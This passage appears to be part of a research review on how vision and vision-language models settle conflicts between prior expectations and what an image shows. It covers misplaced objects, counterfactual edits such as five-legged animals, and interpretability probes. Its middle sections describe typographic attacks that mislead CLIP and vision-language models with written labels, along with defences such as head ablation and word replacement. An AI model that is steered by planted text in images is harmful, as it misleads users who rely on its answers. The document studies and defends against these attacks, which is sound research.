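DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP2 were about ten points less accurate when the background was an unrelated photograph than when it was a single shade, but ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt were slightly more accurate with the photograph. For the three models that did worse, the scrambled photograph lowered accuracy about as much as the intact one. This suggests that visual clutter contributed more to the drop than the meaning of the scene did.

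People chose the right object from ten options in 69.9% of 498 finished pictures. On the same pictures and options, GPT-6 Luna scored 51.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 79.3%. Both models did better on the plain shapes (79.6% and 92.4%, respectively). There is no human score for the plain shapes, so it is unknown whether people's accuracy drops less than the models' from the plain shapes to the finished pictures.

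### Pasted edges, size and hidden parts

A pasted object often has a sharp, unnatural edge, which may never have appeared in a network's training images. Xiao and colleagues' comparison controls for this because the objects in both versions were cut out in the same way. The comparison relies on the difference between the two pasted versions, so the 76.3% alone does not measure how well a classifier handles odd settings.

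Size is another difficulty because it carries information about the class. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects on a black background and tested it on backgrounds from which they had removed the objects. It still classified about 23% correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, probably because the shape and size of the removed area were visible. An elephant pasted into a living room at the size of a chair therefore conflicts with the usual size of an elephant as well as with the setting.

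Covering other objects was the main difficulty in the elephant experiment, and a test can avoid it by discarding positions where anything overlaps.

Photographs taken in the wild have no pasted edges, and their objects have natural sizes and lighting. But they have no matched image of the same animal in the same pose at a familiar location. Beery and colleagues list further problems: poor lighting, motion blur, small or distant animals, vegetation in the way, camouflage and extreme close-ups. *WildIng* (2026), which still uses their pictures, mentions several of these. Any of them can differ between two cameras.

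In its pilot experiment, ORIC keeps the photograph the same and changes the question. In 50 pairs of questions about the same images, four models scored 96–100 when the object suited the scene and about 60 when it did not. Differences between photographs can't explain this drop, but the two questions are about different objects, which may not be equally easy to see. In the full test, 45% of the objects that are present are small, compared with 28% in POPE. Size doesn't explain the whole drop, since GPT-5 found 94% of the large objects in POPE but 84% of those in ORIC.

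### When a model should use the setting

Ignoring the setting makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary photographs. Bersch and colleagues found that models lost about 12 to 16 points of accuracy when objects appeared on a neutral background instead of in their original photograph. Xiao and colleagues found that training a network on random backgrounds made it 17.3 points more accurate on objects in random settings but less accurate on the original photographs.

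As with the six-fingered hand, expectation should decide the answer only when the image is unclear. Suppose the question is whether a photograph of a baseball game shows a ball, and most such photographs do. If no ball is visible, "yes" is a good guess when the photograph is blurred, but it is made up when the photograph is sharp.

People also use the setting to recognise objects, and Xiao and colleagues note that it may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, people can still recognise objects out of context but need more time, as Bruner and Postman's students did with the trick playing cards. Answering correctly but slowly is a different failure from answering wrongly with confidence, and a model that processes every picture in a single pass cannot spend longer on the unusual ones.

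How much a model should rely on the setting also depends on its use. At a shooting range, the setting is good evidence that a dark object in someone's hand is a gun. A gun-detection camera in a school has to recognise a gun where the setting makes one unlikely, without labelling every dark object as a gun.

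## Experiments in which written words contradict the object they are on

Written words are another cue that usually agrees with the object, since a jar labelled "honey" generally contains honey. Unlike fur or grass, they name the object. The best-known failures involve CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI introduced in January 2021 to match pictures with text.

### How CLIP chooses a label

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of labels, whereas CLIP compares a picture with any descriptions its user writes. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each description. The similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

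similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

To classify a picture with CLIP, a user might write "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi", and CLIP picks the description more similar to the picture. The released models multiply the similarities by 100 before softmax turns them into probabilities, so a small difference in similarity can make a large difference in probability. If the similarities are 0.24 for the clock and 0.26 for the taxi, "taxi" gets a probability of 88%.

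*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) trained the two networks to predict which caption belongs to which picture, using 400 million pictures and their captions from the internet. Visible words help with this task because a photograph of a box marked "iPod" probably has a caption that mentions an iPod. Few people write captions that contradict the words visible in a picture, so training does little to reduce the networks' reliance on those words.

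OpenAI had not set out to teach CLIP to read. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to. Goh, Olah and colleagues found that CLIP could connect some written words in several European languages with their meanings. It apparently could not do this for Arabic or Chinese, though it recognised the scripts. This fits the explanation that CLIP learned to read from captions, since its training data had been filtered to English.

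### The apple labelled "iPod"

Goh and colleagues examined the neurons in CLIP's image encoder, which are the individual numbers its layers output. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and a picture of the word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and dollar signs, and OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes how dollar signs could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Later steps receive only the neuron's output, which either a piggy bank or a dollar sign can raise.

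The researchers then put wrong labels on household objects. CLIP recognised a plain apple as a Granny Smith, but classified the same apple as an iPod when it had a piece of paper on it with the word "iPod". Rohin Shah described the iPod answer as nearly certain in a 2021 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, and Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in that answer than in the one it gave for the unlabelled apple.

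Adding the words digitally gave similar results. CLIP's top answer for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. When the word "pizza" was added several times, this fell to 1.5% and the probability of "pizza" rose to 83.7%. For a meerkat overlaid with "iPod", CLIP gave probabilities of 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat". Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, repeated the experiment with an apple labelled "bee", which CLIP classified as a bee with a probability above 98%.

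To measure how often added words change a classifier's answer, Goh and colleagues put words on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classified the results with a simple classifier trained on CLIP's neurons. "Trash" changed the answer to "waste container" in 95.4% of cases, "shark" to "great white shark" in 62.2%, and "meow" to "Siamese cat" in 46.5%. They had searched for words that worked well, so these rates are not typical of words in general.

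Researchers compared CLIP's errors with the Stroop effect, in which people name the colour of ink more slowly and less accurately when the ink spells the name of a different colour. On similar pictures, CLIP did not slow down but made very many errors.

Shah objected to the conclusion that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod. The picture shows an apple with a note that reads "iPod", but CLIP had to complete a caption with a single class name, and no class describes both. He later pointed to examples where better-worded descriptions made such errors much less common. The failure therefore comes partly from the list of answers CLIP was given, as with other conflict images for which the right answer depends on the question.

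### Photographs with handwritten notes

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test. Nine people used their phones to photograph objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The 1,162 photographs show 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, including some relevant to driving, such as "pedestrian". The researchers made two variants of each photograph. In one, they painted over the word in the colour of the note. In the other, they replaced the handwriting with the same word in a digital font. The note appears in all three versions, so its presence alone cannot explain a difference in accuracy between them.

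Every model chose between the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 111 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The first four match pictures with text, as CLIP does, and the rest are vision-language models.

| Model | Word covered | Handwritten | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 (OpenAI) | 97.8 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
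| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels (OpenAI) | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (LAION-2B data) | 98.7 | 69.2 | 52.3 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 | 74.7 |
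| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

The 99 CLIP-type models lost an average of about 26 percentage points of accuracy with handwritten words and 36 with digital ones. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital words are a good substitute for real notes. This holds for CLIP-type models, where digital words caused errors on about 95% of the photographs on which handwritten words had. For the vision-language models, the overlap was only about 62%, although average accuracy was similar with both kinds of words. Digital words can therefore be used to estimate how often a vision-language model fails, but they are a poor guide to which photographs it fails on.

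Scores with handwritten words depended heavily on the training data, ranging from 68% to 92% among versions of ViT-B/16 trained on different collections. One comparison supports the idea that captions teach models to rely on text. A model trained on a web collection scored 88.7%, but one trained only on the pictures in it that OpenAI's CLIP had matched closely to their captions scored 71.2%. Since CLIP responds to written words, this selection probably favoured pictures in which the words of the caption were visible.

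Models that divide the image into smaller patches were generally easier to mislead, perhaps because small patches preserve the shapes of letters. The number of parameters in a CLIP-type model made no clear difference.

### The encoder and the language model

All the LLaVA models in the table use the OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9% on its own. The 34-billion-parameter version scored 84.9%, so a model can still answer correctly when its encoder is easily misled. Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger language model. Larger language models also did better on reading tests, so their resistance to the notes was not due to an inability to read them.

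But larger models do not always do better. LLaVA did no better with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion, and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. In a preliminary experiment, replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that is harder to mislead did not clearly help and reduced overall performance.

### Why models cannot simply ignore words

In the experiments on shape and surface, the outline usually gives the right name for an object. No similar rule works for words, because two medicine bottles can differ only in their labels, and two road signs can have the same shape and colours but different instructions.

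On the web, words mostly appear on the things they name, so a word has a high likelihood ratio as evidence for the object it names. Sticking notes with the wrong names on objects lowers that ratio.

In an experiment that Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, Stanislav Fort added a handwritten-style label with the right answer to each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. A model that recognises objects but cannot read would get full marks on a test that used only misleading words, so a fair test also needs pictures labelled with the right answer.

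### Switching off the parts that carry text

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), an early defence, trained an artificial word to put before the class names in the descriptions and left CLIP itself unchanged. In one configuration, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 63.1% on real photographs with misleading words and from 34.6% to 44.1% on digital ones, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about one point.

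Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the parts of CLIP's image encoder that pass on information about written text. Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention heads, which determine how much each patch contributes to the others. The encoder summarizes the whole image in an extra list of numbers called the class token. Simple classifiers trained on this token at different layers identified the object increasingly well from layer to layer. They could hardly identify the written word in the early layers, but did so with more than 99% accuracy by the end.

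The researchers scored each attention head by the share of its attention that fell on added text. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they blocked heads from writing to the class token and kept each change if it improved results on photographs with a wrong word written on them. They ended the search before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full percentage point. This blocked 4.5–10.1% of the heads, depending on the model, with eight of 144 blocked in the smallest.

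The next table compares this method with a simpler one, in which a text detector finds the words and a program blurs them heavily. The first three columns of figures give accuracy on mislabelled photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The last two give accuracy at identifying the word in a picture from a short list, before and after switching off the heads.

| CLIP model | No defence | Heads off | Text blurred | Reading before | Reading after |
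|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

Both methods changed accuracy on the ordinary photographs by less than one point. Blurring worked better for every model, though it adds a step for each picture, and the model can't read blurred words either. Part of the advantage of working on the heads is that it helps explain the errors. The words misled the model more often when the researchers increased how much these heads drew on the patches, and less often when they reduced it, which is evidence that the heads help cause the errors.

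Hufe and colleagues also tested a CLIP model trained to recognise skin cancer. On one set of images, added text reduced its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off attention heads raised it to 81.4%. Losing the ability to read may be acceptable for skin photographs, which seldom need text, but it is less acceptable for an X-ray on which the letter R marks the patient's right side.

A more selective version would have to separate misleading words from useful ones, which may not be possible with these heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) found that the heads it selected ranked scrambled letters much as they ranked real words, so they appear to respond more to the look of writing than to its meaning. The paper acknowledges that muting them also sacrifices legitimate reading, but it did not measure this loss.

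The method may also do little for vision-language models, because many of them receive the numbers for every patch as well as the class token. Information about the words can therefore still reach the language model.

### Warnings and replacement words

A defence for vision-language models can instead change the prompt or the picture. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) compared these options in *QuISE* on four models from 2025 or earlier, using SCAM and two other collections. One of those two has misleading text whose wording and position suit the scene, and for the other, a vision-language model wrote misleading text to suit each picture.

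The prompt told the model to check the picture for suspicious text or logos before answering, which is milder than telling it to ignore all text. The alternative, QuISE, has the model identify which visible words could affect its answer. It then makes two edited copies of the picture, each replacing those words with different words unrelated to the question or the picture. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the original answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent on pictures with misleading text.

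| Model | Handwritten notes | Text written by a model | All pictures | All, with warning | All, with QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 17.1 | 46.8 | 52.0 | 78.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 11.3 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 73.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 4.5 | 33.2 | 45.2 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1 | 54.8 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 85.8 |

The handwritten notes are no longer a hard test for most of these models, but text tailored to the picture still misleads them. The warning corrected only 19–29% of the errors the text caused and turned 2–13% of the correct answers into wrong ones. QuISE corrected 68–75% of these errors and made about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong.

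In a smaller comparison, two of the models averaged 88.9% without the misleading text and 57.1% with it. Changes that kept the wording, such as slight blurring or a new font, raised the average with text only to 64.6%, while removing or replacing the meaning raised it to 86.6%. Words related to the question had much more influence than unrelated words, even when the unrelated words matched the picture.

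QuISE caused no new errors in 9,006 answers about ordinary aircraft, food and objects. But on questions that require reading, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its normal score with QuISE, and 40% with a single replacement and no check for agreement. The check helps because two different replacements usually lead the model to give two different answers to a question such as "What does the sign say?", so QuISE keeps the original answer.

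## Experiments that edit an image so that a familiar fact is false

If a model is asked to count the legs of a dog edited to have five and answers "four", the error comes from its prior about dogs rather than from a misleading cue in the picture. Most experiments of this kind ask for a count so that the correct answer and the usual answer are different numbers.

### The 2025 baseline

Vo and colleagues tested models on seven kinds of picture. To make the animal pictures, they had OpenAI's o4-mini list 100 well-known species, then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate a side view of each and add a leg. They kept only the pictures in which the extra leg was clearly visible, which left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also used image generators for the logos, but drew the other five kinds with code, which allows exact changes such as adding one stripe to a flag.

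The table gives the average accuracy of five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Every picture appears in three sizes, and the image counts include all three.

| Kind of picture | Change | Images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 273 | 2.12 |
| Car and shoe logos | A stripe, circle or similar element changed | 207 | 6.13 |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 120 | 9.25 |
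| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26.25 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 84 | 2.26 |
| Optical illusions | Half altered so that the well-known answer is wrong | 396 | 50.87 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.44 |
| Average of the seven | | | 17.05 |

The result for animals came almost entirely from GPT-4.1, which scored 9.52%, while the other four models stayed below 1%. About 94% of the wrong answers about legs gave the usual number. The illusions raise the overall average because they use yes/no questions and half of them are unaltered. The models got 78.02% of the original illusions right and 23.74% of the altered ones. The average for the other six kinds of image is 11.4%.

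All five models answered every question correctly on a small set of unedited pictures, so they knew the subjects and the usual counts. Removing the background from the edited pictures raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and lowered the rate of prior-following errors, in which a model gives the usual count, from 75.70% to 35.12%. Accuracy rose only about half as much as these errors fell because other mistakes became more common, which suggests that the models also had some trouble counting.

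GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out later in 2025, did about as badly, but scores have since risen a lot. *SABRE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on this test in August 2026. This figure isn't exactly comparable with 17.05%, because it includes yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?". But the five earlier models averaged 25.11% on those questions when the picture was edited, so the mix of questions can't explain the rise. Newer models may also have trained on some of the pictures, which are public. The 60.3% covers the whole test, so it does not show how well Gemini 3.5 Flash counts legs. On four similar tests, it scored between 70.3% and 90.0%.

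### Matched pairs with small counts

In CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues used Google's Nano Banana image model to make 554 matched pairs of ordinary and edited pictures, covering 379 subjects from geckos to the Starbucks logo. They kept most counts small because models often miscount large numbers of objects even when they have no prior expectation about the count. The 16 models tested averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

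When the models answered wrongly about edited pictures, they gave the usual count 77% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The share was about 74% when they had to supply the number themselves, so the multiple-choice format was not the cause.

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the ordinary pictures (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on the edited ones. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%), did better on the edited pictures. GPT-5.6 Luna, the other closed model, also did worse than the best open models. However, Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off by default, so these scores are for answers given without it. When they switched it on for four open models, accuracy on edited pictures rose by an average of only 3.8 points. They did not try this with Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, which might gain more.

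The models missed removed parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with a part removed, such as an animal with three legs instead of four, and for 22–36% of pictures with a part added, such as a cat with three tails. This may be because a missing leg could be hidden behind another leg, while an extra leg has no such ordinary explanation. Current models also tended to miss the absence of handlebars and spouts in Luo and colleagues' photographs. Models can miss added parts too, as they did with Vo and colleagues' animals, which all had an extra leg.

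Accuracy was 20% for insects and other crawling creatures but 82% for buildings. The rate of prior-following errors was 73% for the crawling creatures and 9% for the buildings. This difference would be expected if a stronger prior causes more errors, since an insect nearly always has six legs, whereas a cottage can easily have three chimneys. But the crawling creatures also have more parts to count, and across all subjects, accuracy on edited pictures fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

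### Prompts that state the usual fact

Sun and colleagues used a harsher test, PriVE-Bench, in which the prompt states the usual fact before asking about the picture. Averaged over five domains, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary images to 46.7% on edited ones. Without the domain that consists of spliced brain scans, it fell from about 83% to about 51%. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy and the averages for all eight models tested, in per cent.

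| Domain | GPT-5, ordinary | GPT-5, edited | All, ordinary | All, edited | All, prior-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected part removed | 97.1 | 57.7 | 84.2 | 52.8 | 43.3 |
| Number of parts changed | 93.2 | 15.1 | 83.1 | 17.0 | 77.9 |
| Fashion logo or pattern changed | 67.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 | 29.5 | 68.4 |
| Feature of a common object changed | 72.6 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 53.9 | 45.5 |

GPT-5 did better on the edited common objects than on the ordinary ones, possibly because a prompt that states an obvious fact resembles a trick question. Sun and colleagues did not report a comparison with neutral prompts, so the effect of the wording is unknown. But the stated fact can't be the main cause of such errors in general, because the counting questions used by Vo and by Alzahrani did not state such a fact.

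Sun and colleagues created PriVE-Bench mainly to test whether a closer view of the edited region helps. They gave the models either a crop of that region or a panel showing the full picture with an enlarged view of the region. They prepared and checked these views in advance, so a model did not have to locate the region itself. The next table gives the change in accuracy on edited images, in percentage points, averaged over all five domains.

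| Model | Crop | Enlarged view added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +10.1 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −2.5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −5.7 | −8.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −7.2 | −5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.6 | −0.7 |

The two closed models benefited from both views, while all six open models did worse with a crop. Across all eight models, crops helped with common objects (+4.4 points), where the changed feature is easy to inspect up close. But neither view improved average accuracy on counting, so the small size of the parts was probably not the main difficulty there.

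Showing the ordinary picture beside the edited one helped more often. It raised GPT-5's accuracy by 7.8 points and the eight models' average accuracy on counting by 12.1 points. But average accuracy fell by 17.4 points when the edit had removed a part. Sun and colleagues suggest that seeing the complete object may have strengthened the models' expectation that the part was there. This remedy also requires a matched ordinary picture, which a real system rarely has.

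### Unclear edits and ambiguous questions

A model could give the usual answer because the edit is hard to see, because it misunderstands the question, or because it can't count. The human results make the first explanation unlikely for CounterCount. Twenty-five people answered each question, and the majority was nearly always right. The comparison with the models is less fair because these people first had to pass a trial of ten pictures, six of them edited, so they knew that strange pictures were likely. The majority vote also hid individual mistakes. Even so, the results indicate that the edits were visible.

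In Vo and colleagues' test, people under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%, but they counted legs almost perfectly when given two seconds. Poor visibility therefore probably doesn't explain the models' score of 2.12% on legs.

To test whether models misunderstood the question, Alzahrani and colleagues warned them that some pictures were altered and told them to "Count only what you actually see". This left little doubt that the question was about the picture, and gave the models some of the information that the human participants had. Average accuracy on edited pictures rose by 4.3 points to 53.8%, about the same gain as from blurring everything except the parts to be counted. People's accuracy hardly changed. Ambiguity and the missing warning can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between models and people. In a similar experiment, Vo and colleagues found that asking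 models to check their answers, or to rely only on details in the picture, helped only slightly.

### Questions about lions and about this lion

Models can also make the opposite mistake, letting one unusual example affect their answer about the whole category. In *VISaGE*, Frank and Allaway (2025) matched 1,601 real photographs of exceptions, such as a lioness, which has no mane, or a three-legged cat, with the same number of typical photographs. They asked 11 small open models either about the category ("Do lions have manes?") or about the individual ("Does this lion have a mane?"). The correct answer is "yes" unless the question is about an individual that is an exception. The table gives the average accuracy of the 11 models.

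| Question | Typical photograph | Exceptional photograph |
|---|---|---|
| About the category | 82% | 39% |
| About the individual | 79% | 71% |

With a photograph of an exception, the models answered "yes" to 39% of the questions about the category and to at most 29% of those about the individual. The difference in wording should have changed nearly every answer, but it changed the rate of "yes" answers by only about ten points. These models therefore tended to treat both kinds of question as being about the picture. This is further evidence that ambiguity does not explain the leg counts, because a model that answers "four" would have to make the reverse mistake and treat a question about this dog as one about dogs in general.

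The evidence is indirect, because the largest of these models has about 12 billion parameters and all the questions were yes/no. The 71% is also consistent with the much lower scores on edited pictures. Lionesses are common, so a model can learn from ordinary training data that they lack manes, but that data probably includes very few five-legged pumas. Using the exact name, as in "Does this lioness have a mane?", raised the average only to 74%.

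### Weak counting or a strong prior

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that if the models were just bad at counting, their errors would be spread over different numbers rather than concentrated on the usual one. But a model with only vague visual information about the legs would also give the usual number most of the time. It would be right to rely on its prior, just as an observer of a blurred six-fingered hand should answer "five". To separate the two explanations, researchers need to test the same skill on pictures that trigger no prior, or weaken the prior without changing the edited picture.

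Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did both in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Their five tasks cover the number of an animal's legs, its colour, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faces, and the position of one object relative to another. Two annotators labelled the main pictures without knowing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the pictures that both labelled as intended, which is another safeguard against unclear edits. The models were already quite accurate on simple abstract versions of the tasks, so they had at least the basic skills.

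To weaken the prior, Wang and colleagues put up to 32 other pictures with their correct answers into the prompt before the question. These examples included both ordinary and edited pictures, with each answer appearing equally often where possible. With 16 examples, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, rose by 27.2 points on conflict images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on conflict images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the models how to format their answers, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture.

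The examples did not change the models' weights or the test picture, so the large gain on conflict images shows that the models could often extract the right answer but did not use it by default. Measurements inside the networks support this conclusion.

Weak counting still explains some of the errors. The examples helped less when an animal had four or five legs than when it had fewer. Wang and colleagues also tested pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, where no particular number is expected. The examples improved accuracy for some counts and reduced it for others, such as 10 and 15. Examples can therefore weaken a model's prior without reliably improving its counting.

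Vo and colleagues' patterned grids also produced both kinds of error. About 56% of the wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells, and the rest were other miscounts. When models counted animal legs, 94% of the wrong answers matched the animal's usual number. The mix of causes therefore probably depends on the task, and overall accuracy does not reveal it.

### The cost of expecting the unusual

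Putting examples in the prompt is a practical remedy because it requires no further training. Wang and colleagues compared five model families at around 30 billion parameters, and examples raised overall accuracy in all five, by 9.7 to 30.3 points. Smaller versions of Qwen3-VL gained less, and their gains were less specific to conflict images. The examples also make the prompt longer, which requires more memory and time.

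Vo and colleagues had less success with this method. Giving o4-mini examples of animals with extra legs did not improve its accuracy, and its responses sometimes included doubts about whether the example answers were correct. Wang and colleagues used different models and mixed ordinary pictures with edited ones, but neither study isolates the reason for the difference in results.

A mixture of ordinary and edited examples may also lead the model to give unusual answers more often, by making unusual pictures seem common. This may explain why examples made the largest Qwen3-VL 29.4 points more accurate at counting legs in conflict images but 6.3 points less accurate in ordinary ones. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall on the other four tasks.

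With these figures, the examples would raise overall accuracy at counting legs only if more than about 18% of the pictures were unusual. If ten of 1,000 pictures were unusual, the model would get about three more of those right and about 62 more of the ordinary ones wrong. That could still be worthwhile if missing an unusual case is much worse than a false alarm, but a test made up only of edited pictures would measure the improvement without measuring the added errors on ordinary pictures.

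## Interventions inside networks that show how a conflict is settled

Wang and colleagues' examples improved models' answers without changing the picture, which suggests that models often detect an odd feature, such as a fifth leg, but still give the answer that prior expectations favor. To test this more directly, researchers read and alter the numbers inside open models, whose weights anyone can download.

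Researchers mainly use four tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the picture, such as the number of legs, from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. Attention weights measure how much each attention head draws on each part of the picture and the question. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some internal numbers from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. In ablation, they switch off a component, usually by setting its output to zero, to test whether the answer depends on it.

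### Whether the network registers the fifth leg

Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on LLaVA-OneVision-S, whose language model has only half a billion parameters. They trained the probes on 5,598 generated pictures of mammals with four or five legs and tested them on 696 others. They repeated this with plain rectangles, which have no usual number. The table shows accuracy in per cent; guessing would score 50.

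| Source of the answer | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder's output | 95.26 | 99.42 |
| Probe after conversion for the language model | 91.24 | 98.41 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08 | 100.00 |
| The model itself | 49.71 | 65.52 |

The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, although the probes could usually distinguish them from four-legged ones. Vo and colleagues conclude that the image encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it.

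The results on rectangles suggest that the prior is not the only problem. The model got about a third of the rectangles wrong with no prior to mislead it, even though a probe on its last layer made no errors. Cropping the animal pictures to the lower half weakened the prior but did not make the model count correctly. It then called only 78.30% of the five-legged animals four-legged, but its overall accuracy fell to 41.95%.

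A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Gemini had added the fifth leg to an existing picture, so the probe may have partly detected traces of editing. Because the probe is trained on thousands of examples of this one task, it can also find information that the model never uses.

Comparing a model's right and wrong answers to edited pictures avoids the problem of editing traces. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana. Probes could identify the colour a tenth of the way through every network, and almost perfectly by the middle. The probes' confidence was about the same whether the model then favoured "blue" or "yellow", so weak information about the colour does not explain the errors.

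The researchers then replaced the internal numbers from the blue banana with those from a yellow one, at every position in one layer. This switched 60–84% of the answers to the usual colour in the nine models tested. Replacing only the numbers for the text switched at most 2%. The answer therefore depends on colour information stored with the image patches. But the experiment gives the model a yellow banana's data, so it does not explain why a model sometimes answers "yellow" when its data comes from a blue one.

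### Raising attention to the counted parts

Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention models gave to the marked parts when choosing an answer to a counting question. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the parts 35.2% more attention when its answer was right than when it was wrong, and Gemma 3 4B gave them 19.6% more. This correlation doesn't show that the extra attention led to the right answers, because a clearly visible part could both attract attention and be easier to count.

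The researchers therefore changed the attention directly. In the 5–10% of heads that best picked out the marked parts, they doubled or tripled the relative weight of those parts, and in some versions blocked the rest of the picture. Across 14 open models, average accuracy on edited pictures rose by 3.3 points and prior-following errors fell by 4.0 points. Every model improved, by 0.9 to 5.8 points. The change adds no visual information, so the models must have left some of the evidence unused before it.

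These gains are close to the most this method can achieve, because the researchers marked the parts by hand and chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Most of the errors remained, so insufficient attention, at least the kind this method can correct, explains only a small share of them.

It is also uncertain whether those particular heads matter. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, selected 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by how much they attended to the relevant part of a picture. Forcing these heads to attend to a chosen region steered the answers no better than doing the same to random heads from the same layers. But for two of the 12 sets, preventing the heads from attending to the picture reduced the model's ability to recognise objects more than it did for any of 250 random sets. Claims about special heads therefore need comparison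 with many random sets.

### Blue strawberries and steering vectors

Most of the research on colour uses Visual CounterFact, a dataset that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors*. They took photographs of 575 objects with a well-known colour and changed the hue while keeping the texture and shading. For another 877 pictures, they resized two objects that normally differ in size by at least a factor of ten, so that, for example, a fly appears larger than a strawberry.

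Three models answered two kinds of question about each picture, one about the object shown, such as "What color is this strawberry?", and one about its usual colour, such as "What color are most strawberries?" When the object was recoloured, the models answered 82–84% of the questions about the object shown correctly, but only 38–47% of those about its usual colour. They answered 84–87% of the usual-colour questions correctly when the object had its normal colour, so they generally knew the usual colours.

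Golovanevsky and colleagues used the two questions to build steering vectors. For each edited picture, they subtracted the model's internal numbers for the "most" question from those for the "this" question, then averaged the differences. Adding this average during a later run pushes the model towards the picture, and subtracting it pushes towards the prior. On average, steering towards the picture switched the answer from the usual one to the visible one for 92.5% of answers about colour and 74.6% of answers about size.

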